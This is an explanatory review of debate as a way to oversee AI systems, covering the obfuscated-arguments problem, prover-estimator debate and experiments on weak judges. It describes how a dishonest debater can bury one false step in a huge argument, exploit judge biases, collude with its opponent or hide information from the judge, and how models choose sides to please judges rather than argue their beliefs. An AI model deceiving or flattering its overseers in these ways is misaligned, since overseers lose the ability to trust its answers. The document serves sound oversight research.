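Nobody can copy a person, so Barnes and colleagues had to approximate cross-examination with human debaters. One method was to go back and replay the debate if a debater gave an answer the opponent hadn't expected, which required both to act in good faith. The team says cross-examination seemed promising in several practical examples, but this is weak evidence because they mostly tested their rules among themselves. They also think a sufficiently evasive debater might still defeat it. Cross-examination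 would not have helped with the city's transport plan, because Bob's claims there were already clear.

### Words the judge doesn't know

The judge in the debate over the huge proof could follow an inference about functors without knowing what a functor is, but only if each word keeps the same meaning. Mathematicians use "normal" for many unrelated properties. If Bob says that every object of some kind is normal and that every normal object has a certain property, the conclusion follows only if he uses "normal" in the same sense both times. A judge who doesn't know the subject has to rely on Alice to point out a change in meaning, and cross-examination would let her ask Bob for both definitions.

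Definitions are less useful outside mathematics. Irving and colleagues say that a judge can verify that debaters have followed a mechanical procedure correctly, even if it involves unfamiliar concepts. But people often reason with concepts in ways that nobody has managed to turn into a procedure. An experienced doctor may be right that a patient "looks ill" without being able to give rules for recognizing it. If the judge lacks the doctor's experience, the debaters may have no simpler claim to offer in place of "the patient looks ill".

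### Three statements at a time

A judge who understands every statement may still lose track of the debate. Irving and colleagues imagine a 100-statement debate with a judge who can follow only three statements in a row. In theory, this judge can still decide every problem in PSPACE, much as a beginner can judge a game of Go one move at a time.

Go suits this kind of judge because the board shows nearly everything that matters from earlier moves, but an ordinary argument has no equivalent. Among 100 statements there are 4,950 pairs, and only 197 of them, or 4 percent, fall within three consecutive statements. If Bob's statement 80 contradicts his statement 4, the judge won't notice unless Alice points it out.

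Under Barnes and colleagues' rules, debaters can label a piece of text and quote it later, and the judge can trust that the quotation is accurate. Alice can therefore easily show that two of Bob's statements are inconsistent by quoting them side by side. But if the inconsistency appears only when the judge compares ten statements, Alice has to condense them first, and Bob can dispute her summary.

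## Whether the honest debater can find the flaw in a very large argument

In the dispute over the charity's accounts, Alice challenged Bob's figure for March because she knew the true total for every month. If she had known only that a single false payment made his annual total wrong, she would have had a 1 in 12 chance of picking the right month and then a 1 in 100 chance of picking the right payment. Her overall chance would have been 1 in 1,200, the same as if she had picked a payment at random from the whole year.

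The other 1,199 times, the judge would see a receipt that matched Bob's figure and give him the win. Checking a single step is enough only if the honest debater can name the right one. The error-pointing debates in which the judge reads so few bits assume the honest debater can do this, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave the debaters unlimited computation.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

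If an argument has *n* steps and one of them is false, a random challenge finds it with probability 1/*n*. With 1,200 steps, Alice would need 5,524 random challenges for a 99 percent chance of exposing Bob at least once, and by then the judge could have read every receipt four times. With a million steps, she would need about 4.6 million. If 10,000 of the million steps were false, 459 challenges would be enough, so the danger comes from arguments that very few false steps can ruin.

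The judge also learns almost nothing from Alice's silence. If she has a one-in-a-million chance of exposing a flaw when there is one, her silence multiplies the odds that the argument has no flaw by only 1.000001.

Barnes and Christiano's team at OpenAI ran debates between people about physics and found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that an equally expert opponent couldn't locate, even when both knew the conclusion was wrong. Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020.

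Someone can be sure an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is, as a simple example from arithmetic shows. If *p* is an odd prime, dividing 2^(*p*−1)^ by *p* always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime. The calculation proves that 91 has smaller factors without revealing that they are 7 and 13.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a liar could use this. Take a number hundreds of digits long that is the product of two large primes. Bob says that it is prime, splits the possible factors into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. Alice can run a more reliable version of the remainder test, so she knows that at least one of his claims is false. But to keep choosing a range that contains a factor, she would have to find one, and RSA encryption is secure only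 if nobody can do that efficiently. Bob can make this argument without knowing the factors himself.

A judge who knew that factors are hard to find could discount Alice's failure to name one, but the physics arguments had no such obvious warning sign.

### How to hide a false claim among a million

A dishonest debater can also build these arguments without number theory. Suppose Bob wants to show that a dam is safe when it isn't. He picks a statement that both debaters consider 50 percent likely, such as that an old survey of the site was accurate. He then makes two claims: the survey was accurate, and if it was accurate, the dam is safe. In formal logic, the second claim is false only if the survey was accurate and the dam is unsafe. So exactly one of the claims is false, and neither debater knows which.

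By wording the claims carefully, Bob can split both again so that only one of the four is false. After 10 rounds there are 1,024 claims, and after 20 there are more than a million, but still only one is false. Barnes now thinks this method may not work for every statement. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, she wrote that fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organized might be enough to defeat it.

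Honest arguments can be just as long, and a single false step could ruin many of them too. An expert may have good reason to be 90 percent sure of something and still need an enormous argument to show a layperson why. A dishonest opponent can then say that there must be an error somewhere in it, which is what an honest opponent would say about an obfuscated argument. If the judge sides with the doubter in such cases, long true arguments lose, but siding with the debater making the argument lets dishonest debaters win with obfuscated ones.

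### Whether stronger debaters would do better

More capable debaters can search further, and they may also have concepts that make searching unnecessary. Barnes points out that someone who understands the mathematics behind a primality test can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma about it is correct, but cannot quickly check the claims about ranges of possible factors. A more capable honest debater might also find a better argument for the truth, one that uses several independent lines of evidence. Barnes thinks the honest debaters in the OpenAI experiments may have missed such arguments.

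But Bob becomes more capable too, and he can build a larger argument. He never has to write it all out, because he states only the claims on the branch that the debate follows. With ten more rounds of splitting, he states 20 more claims and multiplies the number of places where the error could be by 1,024. If Alice became a thousand times faster at checking claims, he could cancel out her improvement by adding those ten rounds.

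An honest superhuman debater facing a superhuman opponent might therefore be no more likely to find the flaw than an honest human facing another human. A new concept that narrows Alice's search helps her far more than extra speed, but nobody knows how often more capable debaters come up with such concepts. Changing the rules of debate may be a safer way to help her than relying on her to become more capable.

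### Making the debater write everything down

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires a debater to write out the argument. The debaters follow a fixed procedure for answering the question, such as a plan for reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Some steps are mechanical, and others need a human judgement, such as whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. When people always give the same judgement on the same question, the debate uses error-pointing. Bob writes down the result of every step, and Alice names one that doesn't follow from the earlier results. The judge then checks that step, which takes at most one human judgement.

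Alice can find a false step by carrying out the procedure once herself. For a procedure of *T* steps, each honest debater's work grows no faster than *T* log *T*, where the logarithmic factor comes from keeping track of positions. If *T* grows only polynomially with the length of the question, so does the work. Alice wins even if Bob has unlimited computing power, because he still can't reach a false answer without a false step.

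The debaters use what they learned in training to predict the human judgements needed along the way, rather than asking people for them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that assuming these predictions are accurate may overestimate what AI systems can do.

These rules block the argument about prime factors. Bob would have to write out about 10³⁰⁸ divisions to show in this way that a 617-digit number has no factors, which is impossible. But the rules also limit honest debaters. To defend a large piece of software, Alice has to explain in full why every part works, in steps that a person could check. She gets no credit for a correct intuition she can't spell out, and some true conclusions may have no written argument of manageable length.

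### When people disagree about a step

People may also give different answers to the same question. In the caffeine review, perhaps three people in four would say that a study has a clear flaw. The correct entry for that step is then a probability of 0.75.

In this version of the debate, Bob states a probability at each step, and the debaters produce the outcome together. Each picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, then they add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If they pick 0.8 and 0.5, the result is 0.3, which is below 0.75, so the study counts as flawed. The result is random as long as one of them picks at random, so a dishonest debater can't choose a convenient series of outcomes, as Alice did with the 60 dry days at the reservoir.

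Alice can stop the debate at any step where she thinks Bob's probability is wrong. The judge then asks many people that question and compares the share who say yes with Bob's probability. If she never stops the debate, the outcome of the last step decides it.

Small misstatements can still add up. Suppose a conclusion holds only if people answer yes to all of 1,000 questions, and they would always answer yes. If Bob puts the probability of each yes at 99.9 percent instead of 100, the chance of reaching the right conclusion falls to 37 percent. To stop him, Alice would have to prove that he was wrong by a tenth of a percentage point.

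Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume a Lipschitz condition, as Kovařík and Carey did for feature debate. Changing each judgement's probability by at most *δ* must change the final answer's probability by less than *K* × *δ*, for some fixed *K*. When all 1,000 answers have to be yes, *K* must be more than 600. If only a majority have to be yes and each answer is yes with probability 2/3, a *K* of 6 is enough for any number of questions.

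### Nineteen million answers to one question

To settle a disputed step, the judge in the published protocol collects

*r* = 192 *d*² log 100

answers, where *d* is 150*K* rounded up and the logarithm is natural. When *K* is 1, *d* is 150 and *r* is about 19.9 million. When *K* is 6, *r* is about 716 million. The length of the procedure doesn't appear in the formula, so a procedure a thousand times longer needs no more answers if *K* stays the same. But *r* grows with the square of *K*, and the method saves human effort only if *K* is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps.

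These constants were convenient for the proof, and nobody optimized them. They allow the judge to measure a probability to within 1/1,200 with at most a 2 percent chance of a larger error. Hoeffding's inequality, another standard bound, shows that 3.3 million answers are enough for the same precision. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* contains a computer-checked Lean proof that the protocol gives correct results, though it counts only the judgements. Its constants differ from the paper's, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise trusting the formalized ones.

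A practical version could accept less precision. A thousand people's answers usually give a probability to within about 3 percentage points. If *K* is 1, Bob can misstate every judgement by 3 points and still move the probability of the final answer by less than 3 points. When *K* is large, even tiny misstatements matter, so getting enough precision would take impractically many people's answers.

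The honest debaters also need a lot of computation. In the proof, they estimate each step by sampling simulated judgements. With a million steps and *K* equal to 1, they need about 80 million samples per step, or 80 trillion in total. This is still polynomial, and a model that could state the probabilities directly might avoid most of the sampling. A single debate guarantees the honest side only a 60 percent chance of winning, so reaching 99 percent takes a majority vote over about 130 debates.

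All of this deals with random variation in people's answers. If most people make the same mistake about a study, asking more people won't correct it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when human judgement is wrong on some of the questions.

### Giving a probability instead of naming the error

When an argument is too long to write out, an honest debater may know that it contains an error but have no way to find it. In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed for this case, she doesn't have to. One debater, the prover, gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into claims. The other, the estimator, only states how probable the claims are. The debate goes as follows:

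1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. The prover also breaks the claim it refers to into a few smaller claims. A fixed rule determines whether the larger claim is true, given which smaller ones are.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false smaller claims.
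4. A random draw picks one combination according to those probabilities, and the rule gives the larger claim a value of 1 (true) or 0 (false).
5. The prover scores this value minus the estimator's earlier probability after saying "too low", the reverse after saying "too high", and nothing after saying "about right". The estimator's score is the prover's with the sign reversed.
6. The prover picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat steps 2 to 5 for that claim. At the last level, a human judgement of the claim replaces the random draw.

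Each round's score counts for more than the previous round's. The prover also receives a small opening reward if a random draw based on the estimator's first probability matches the prover's answer.

Suppose the prover is lying and has broken a false claim into ten smaller ones, all of which must be true for the larger claim to hold. One is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives the larger claim a probability of 0 and predicts that exactly one of the ten is false, each with equal probability. Every draw from those probabilities includes a false claim, so the larger claim comes out false, as the estimator predicted, and the prover scores nothing.

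Each of the ten claims now has a probability of 90 percent. The prover picks one, says that 90 percent is too low, and asks for a human judgement. The prover gains 0.1 if the claim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so its average gain is zero. Saying "too high" does no better. If the honest debater had been required to name the false claim, the dishonest prover would have won nine times out of ten.

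### Why the estimator can keep up

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover can't tell apart from the truth on average. The estimator can use the prover's abilities and doesn't need vastly more computation than the prover. If the prover could recognize claims whose probabilities were too high, the estimator could use that ability to lower them.

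The proof starts with an estimator that assigns equal probability to every combination of true and false claims. If the prover could run a test that distinguishes these probabilities from the truth, the probabilities are adjusted so that the test fails. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test is left. But every adjustment uses the true answers, which nobody has when the question is hard. The proof therefore shows only that a good estimator exists, and developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds one.

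The estimator also can't handle many claims at once. If the prover breaks each claim into *q* smaller ones, the bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^3*q*^, which is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten.

### Arguments that survive small doubts

A dishonest estimator can use the same method against a true argument by spreading a little doubt over all its claims. Suppose the correct answer is yes but the estimator gives it a probability of 0, and the prover breaks the argument down three times. At each level, the estimator has to doubt the smaller claims enough to stay consistent with its earlier probabilities. The table shows how many percentage points too low its probability for a true claim must be.

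| Claim in dispute | Ten claims below, all of which must be true | Two-thirds of the claims below are true, and a majority is enough |
|---|---|---|
| The answer itself | 100 | 100 |
| After one breakdown | 10 | 25 |
| After two | 1 | 6.25 |
| After three, judged by a person | 0.1 | 1.56 |

Suppose each round's scores count four times as much as the previous round's, with the last round counting in full. The opening reward is then 1/256, or about 0.0039, and the estimator's lie stops the prover from getting it. If only a majority of claims must be true, the prover wins 0.0156 in the last round, so the estimator loses more than it gains by lying. If every claim must be true, the prover wins only 0.001, so the estimator gains more than it loses.

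Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be stable. It is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most an *ε* chance of being reversed, the larger claim has at most a *ρε* chance. Their example is a drug that two-thirds of published studies found effective. As with Li and colleagues' two-thirds majority of papers, overturning the conclusion requires discrediting a quarter of the favourable studies, so *ρ* is 4.

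When all ten claims must be true, *ρ* is 10. Scores that grew tenfold each round would reward honesty again, but training would become very slow, because the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as *ρ* to the power of the number of levels. With six levels of ten claims, that is about a million debates, no better than challenging claims at random. With a *ρ* of 4, it is about 4,000.

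Mathematical proofs are usually unstable, because one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. Other unstable claims are that all of a million doors are locked, that an odd number of them are locked, and that 50 out of 99 papers support an assumption. The claim that some door is unlocked is stable, because the prover can name the door. When a question's arguments are unstable, the debate tends to reject the prover's answer, even when it is true and both debaters know it.

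Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable where people's judgements are imprecise, because an argument that depends on exact values for many imprecise claims deserves suspicion anyway. They suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. Brown-Cohen and Irving say a stable argument always exists when enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. But someone still has to establish that the evidence is independent, which was the difficulty with the ten safety tests that shared an assumption. Whether most important questions have stable arguments is unknown.

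### What the theorem guarantees

If an argument with *d* levels is *ρ*-stable, and the honest prover can correctly answer every claim in it, telling the truth earns the prover an average of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1)^. A prover that often gives wrong answers earns less against a good estimator. If the training lets the estimator adapt fully to the prover before the prover changes again, and the training settles into a stable state, the prover answers more than a 1 − 5*ε* fraction of the questions correctly.

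These conditions are strict. For more than 95 percent correct answers, *ε* is 0.01. With three levels and a *ρ* of 4, the prover must then have an argument that it can answer correctly for all but about 1 question in 25,600, and the same limit applies to stability. If training fails to produce mostly correct answers, the prover's average score falls below a known threshold, so developers could detect the failure.

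The first version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the paper's six authors found and corrected the error, and the guarantees described here come from the version dated July 2026.

Barnes was impressed by the technical work but doesn't think it solves the examples from 2020. She thinks the difficulty was always telling long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, since a judge could keep liars from winning by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Irving agreed that the result shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of how serious the problem is.

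The theorem is more encouraging about debaters' ability, because it compares the estimator's computation with the prover's and so can hold for debaters of any strength. The human judge still decides only the last claim. But the estimator must have access to all the information the prover has. Irving says that a prover stronger than the estimator, or very different from it, could find arguments that the estimator couldn't defend against.

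A prover could also exploit people's biases. One commenter, Charlie Steiner, imagined judges who rate any gloomy claim as improbable. The prover writes the claims, so it could word them to make the judges' ratings inconsistent, then penalize the estimator either for disagreeing with the judges or for contradicting itself. Irving called such biases a big issue.

### From a theorem to a safety case

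A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketched one based on debate, using both theoretical and experimental evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer prover-estimator debate as part of the theoretical evidence, because it gives a reason to expect that a system trained to win debates would answer honestly. They add that the sketch has many other gaps. For example, the theorem doesn't address systematic human errors or stop debaters from hiding information in the claims they write.

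There is also little experimental evidence. Irving wrote in 2025 that experiments since the OpenAI work had been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes would prefer experiments in which well-trained judges study each debate closely. She wants these experiments to test whether debate gives the right answer very reliably, not just whether it beats an alternative by a statistically significant margin.

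Arcadia Alignment later studied whether a stronger search for flaws makes answers more accurate. One AI model proposed solutions to programming problems, formal mathematics problems and visual puzzles, another criticized them, and a weaker model judged. The experimenters imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then favouring those that did best with the judge. Solutions were generally more accurate with a critic than with the judge alone. Favouring the most effective critiques over typical ones made no significant difference, but the main experiment had only 28 problems, and the experimenters call the result inconclusive.

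The critics couldn't reason privately before they wrote. They often raised and withdrew several supposed flaws before reaching a real one, which made the judge suspicious of the correct criticism. An honest debater searching a huge argument in public could have the same trouble. But the critics were checking ordinary solutions to fairly short problems, and nobody had designed the solutions to make their flaws impossible to locate.

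Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case sketch, has proposed a way to study how often stable arguments exist. Debaters would argue to a judge who can't see the proof about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The dishonest debater could describe a different proof that is also correct, so the honest debater couldn't win by finding a mathematical error. It would have to argue about which proof a textbook would likely use, and Pfau says it is unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

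## Whether stronger debaters make judges more accurate or less

More capable debaters should find more flaws in each other's arguments, but they should also lie more convincingly, and the judge would be no more capable than before. Researchers disagree about which effect will be larger.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, expect better debaters to produce better verdicts, as long as their ability to refute arguments grows along with their ability to make them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, instead describe the worry that advanced AI systems may learn to exploit the prior beliefs, intuitions and biases people rely on. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI was more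 persuasive than debate champions, but that result compares AI with people, whereas debate sets two equally strong AI systems against each other.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, offer a way to state the disagreement exactly. They use Elo ratings, which predict the result of a chess game from the difference between the two players' ratings. Each debater gets one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending false ones. If *C* is the honest debater's rating and *F* is the liar's, the honest debater wins with probability

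1 / (1 + 10^(*F* − *C*)/400^).

Stronger debaters make the judge more accurate only if they improve more at defending the truth than at defending falsehoods. Under the Elo formula, the judge's accuracy depends on the gap between the honest and dishonest debaters' ratings. The judge is right 64 percent of the time when the honest debater is rated 100 points higher, 76 percent at 200 points, and 91 percent at 400 points. If greater ability adds 500 points to both ratings, the gap doesn't change, so the judge is right exactly as often as before.

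### Stories the judge couldn't read

Several research teams have tested debate on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues held one-turn and two-turn debates on these questions, with people as debaters and judges. According to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), neither kind of debate significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

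In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had more success with longer debates and experienced debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. The debaters read a science-fiction story that the judge never saw. In each turn they could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software marked as genuine. The judge chose when to stop and incurred a small penalty for each extra round.

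Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters and both people and models as judges. Each debate had three rounds and a 900-word limit for the whole transcript. To make the debaters more persuasive, they generated 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model predicted the judge would prefer.

Both teams compared debate with consultancy, but here the single adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts when the judge chose between two answers.

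| Debaters or adviser | Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | about 50 | 74 | 84 |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | about 50 | 80 | 78 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4-Turbo | 48 | 54 | 76 |

When GPT-4-Turbo could read the whole story, it was right 92.5 percent of the time. Debate therefore closed about 60 percent of the gap between a judge with no help and one with all the evidence.

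In the experiments by Michael and colleagues, people were stronger debaters than GPT-4. Replacing GPT-4 with people made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate when they heard from a single adviser, although neither change was statistically significant. As a single adviser, GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges were right 87 percent of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74 percent of the time when it argued for the right one. When a human adviser argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 60 percent of the time.

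### How much of the story the judge saw

The stories in Michael and colleagues' experiments averaged 27,700 characters. Judges saw an average of 3.5 percent of the story, or about 970 characters, in debates between people, and 5.8 percent, or about 1,600 characters, with human advisers. The judges did better with debates, even though they saw less of the story. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more believable when an opponent who has read the story fails to refute it, while an adviser has to support everything with quotations.

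GPT-4 debaters quoted about 127 new characters per round for 3.8 rounds, or roughly 1.7 percent of a story. Thirty-five percent of what they quoted had already appeared in the debate.

The stories in Khan and colleagues' study had a median length of about 7,000 tokens, or roughly 5,000 words. Even if the debaters had filled all 900 words with quotations, the judge would have seen less than a fifth of a median-length story. The real share was smaller because the transcripts also contained the debaters' own arguments.

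These figures don't show how accuracy depends on the share, because neither team varied the share by itself. Khan and colleagues came closest by running debates of up to six rounds. GPT-4-Turbo judged about as well in long debates as in short ones, while weaker judges did significantly worse after the second round. But each extra round added both argument and quotation, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

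The stories are also short enough to read in about 20 minutes. If a question depended on 1,000 such stories and the debaters still quoted 970 characters, the judge would see 0.0035 percent of the text. Michael and colleagues consider their results promising for much larger bodies of knowledge, but nobody in these experiments judged a debate about anything that large. Khan and colleagues call it an open question whether their approach would work when the judge needs much more evidence.

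The choice of quotations seems to have mattered more than their number. Khan and colleagues read the debates that human judges got wrong and found that in 67 percent of them, the honest debater had chosen quotations badly, often missing a passage that would have settled the question. Michael and colleagues found a similar problem in 46 percent of their judges' mistakes, though there were only about 24 mistakes. Better debaters could correct such errors. But in 26 percent of the mistaken verdicts Khan and colleagues examined, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and more skill might not help there.

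### Quotations without arguments

Khan and colleagues also tried debates in which the debaters could only quote, and others in which they could only argue. GPT-4-Turbo judged most accurately when it had quotations alone, and adding arguments made it less accurate. It was least accurate with arguments alone, because the liar could invent a different story.

This looks like evidence against the view that debaters' claims reduce how much evidence a judge needs to see. But in the dispute over the charity's accounts, the rules forced the debaters to narrow their disagreement over each false claim to a receipt that would expose it. The debaters in these experiments didn't have to narrow their dispute to a single passage, and the judge decided on the whole transcript. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the original proposal was stricter.

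A good writer has more ways to influence a judge who forms an overall impression. GPT-4-Turbo tended to favour longer arguments, even when they were less truthful, and it sometimes accepted quotations that the software had marked as unverified. A stronger debater could exploit such biases, and Khan and colleagues limited the length of arguments partly for this reason.

### More persuasive debaters and more persuasive advisers

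To measure the effect of skill, Khan and colleagues ran a tournament between 20 debaters, made from four language models with different amounts of help in choosing and improving their arguments. Debaters with higher overall ratings had a larger advantage when they defended the correct answer. Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself, so that the two sides were equally strong. The judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

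With a single adviser, by contrast, the judge's accuracy fell as advisers became more persuasive. The advisers improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones, and the judge had no way to know which kind of answer an adviser was defending.

Arnesen and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates against copies of itself. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on earlier human verdicts, again could not see the stories. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, even though the training used no correct answers. Training an adviser to persuade the same judge produced no such gain.

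Much of debate's advantage in that experiment came from the judge hearing both sides. When the judge instead read two one-sided cases, written by advisers who couldn't see each other's arguments, it got most of the accuracy gain that debate gave. But with this method, the judge didn't become more accurate as the advisers improved.

The honest side's advantage may partly come from how developers train the models. Khan and colleagues used models that had already learned to be honest, and these often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. A system that had learned to deceive might not concede.

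It is also unclear whether the ratings measure what persuades people. Khan and colleagues tested two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, with human judges. As expected, the judges were less accurate than with GPT-4-Turbo. But they were about equally accurate with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, even though model judges had rated those two debaters 139 points apart.

### When the judge can see everything

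In the story experiments, a judge who could read the story would have had little need for the debaters. Kenton and colleagues therefore added tasks in which nothing was hidden from the judge, who was instead a weaker model than the debaters. Their nine tasks included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. Gemini Pro 1.5 played both debaters, and the judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a much smaller model, to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

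Debate beat a single adviser on average for every type of task. That is a low bar, as Kenton and colleagues point out, because the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. A harder test is whether the judge does better with a debate than by simply answering the question. On text questions with nothing hidden, the results were:

| Judge | Effect of debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
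| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Slightly better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma 7B was too weak a judge to learn much from the debates, and that Gemini Pro 1.5 had nothing to gain from debaters no more capable than itself. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 are the most relevant judges, and debate helped them little or not at all.

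When the stronger model argued for the answer it would have given anyway, judges noticed its errors far more often in a debate than with a single adviser, but they also rejected its correct answers somewhat more often.

Kenton and colleagues then compared debaters of different strengths. When the judge couldn't see the article, stronger debaters made its verdicts more accurate, as in the story experiments. When nothing was hidden from the judge, debaters defending the truth still had an advantage, but it didn't clearly grow with skill, and accuracy changed little. These results are weak evidence about superhuman debaters, because no debater was a more capable model than the main judge, Gemini Pro 1.5. A second comparison, with Gemini Pro 1.0 as judge, gave broadly similar results.

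### When a stronger critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigates why debate helps some judges and not others. A model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and an equally strong critic said whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct, and it could see both the problem and the solution. The critic could agree with the solution and both sides could win, so the game wasn't zero-sum.

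The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone, and how much the judge improved when a critic took part as well as the proposer. The last column is in percentage points of macro-F1, which weights performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally.

| Debaters | Judge | Debater alone | Judge alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
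| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The gains in the first three rows are statistically significant, though the gain for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. A bigger lead over the judge did not always mean a bigger gain. Qwen3.5-35B's solve rate was 13 percentage points higher than its judge's, yet it gave the judge no help, while Qwen3.5-122B led its judge by less than 9 points and helped considerably.

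Based on only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues hypothesize that two conditions must hold for debate to help. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing a correct solution. The judge also checked much less once a critic had spoken, and treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself.

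If they are right, greater ability helps when it lets the critic make a true objection that the judge can confirm. A superhuman critic would easily find true objections, but its best ones might be too hard for the judge to check.

### A rating for the judge as well

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimate how accuracy would change as the gap in ability grows. They treat oversight as a game between a "Guard", which in debate is the judge, and a "Houdini", which tries to defeat the oversight. The debaters play Houdini. The method works as follows:

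1. Every model plays Guard against every model playing Houdini, and the experimenters record how often the Guard wins.
2. They fit two Elo ratings to each model, one for each role.
3. They compare these ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.
4. They fit a line to the results. It can be flat for models too weak to play the game, rise as ability increases, and become flat again once further ability no longer helps.

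On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to test truthfulness, the judge's rating rose with its general ability, but the debaters' rating stayed flat, so more capable debaters were neither better nor worse at defeating the judge. Engels and colleagues expected this because the debaters oppose each other, and improvements on the two sides cancel out. They found similar patterns on two other question sets. On a fourth, greater ability made little difference in either role.

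The same method estimates the chance of success for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Two steps that each succeed 72 percent of the time would succeed together about 52 percent of the time. Engels and colleagues choose the number of steps that maximizes the overall chance of success.

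They estimate that debate has a 51.7 percent chance of success if the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. A 400-point gap means people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. The estimates for their other games are much lower: 13.5 percent for Mafia (a game of hidden identities), 10.0 percent for finding backdoors in code, and 9.4 percent for a simulated escape attempt. All four rates fall further for stronger systems.

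Debate had the highest success rate of the four, but 51.7 percent would be poor for a safety measure. Engels and colleagues modelled their debates on those of Kenton and colleagues, in which the judge chose between two answers, so a judge who guessed at random in a single debate would be right half the time.

The estimate also depends on the debaters opposing each other. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced systems might collaborate to deceive the judge. If Bob deliberately lets Alice's false claims pass, the judge can infer nothing from his silence. Making the two debaters equally strong, as self-play does, does not prevent this.

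### Debaters who believe the wrong answer

In the experiments with known answers, the "honest" debater was the one defending the correct answer. In practice, a debater might sincerely believe something false.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied this with moral dilemmas and other subjective questions. They counted a model as believing an answer if it gave that answer repeatedly, including when they reworded the question. Of 300 questions, they kept the 145 on which all four models were consistent. The models then debated one another, with a weaker model as the judge.

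The models won more often when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But when another model compared arguments side by side, it gave higher ratings to those that went against the debater's beliefs, especially for clarity and relevance.

Before some of the debates, a model read a description of a judge likely to disagree with it, then chose which side to defend. The models tended to choose the side they expected the judge to favour rather than the one they believed. This is a problem for training because a debater that learns to tell judges what they want to hear can win without being honest.

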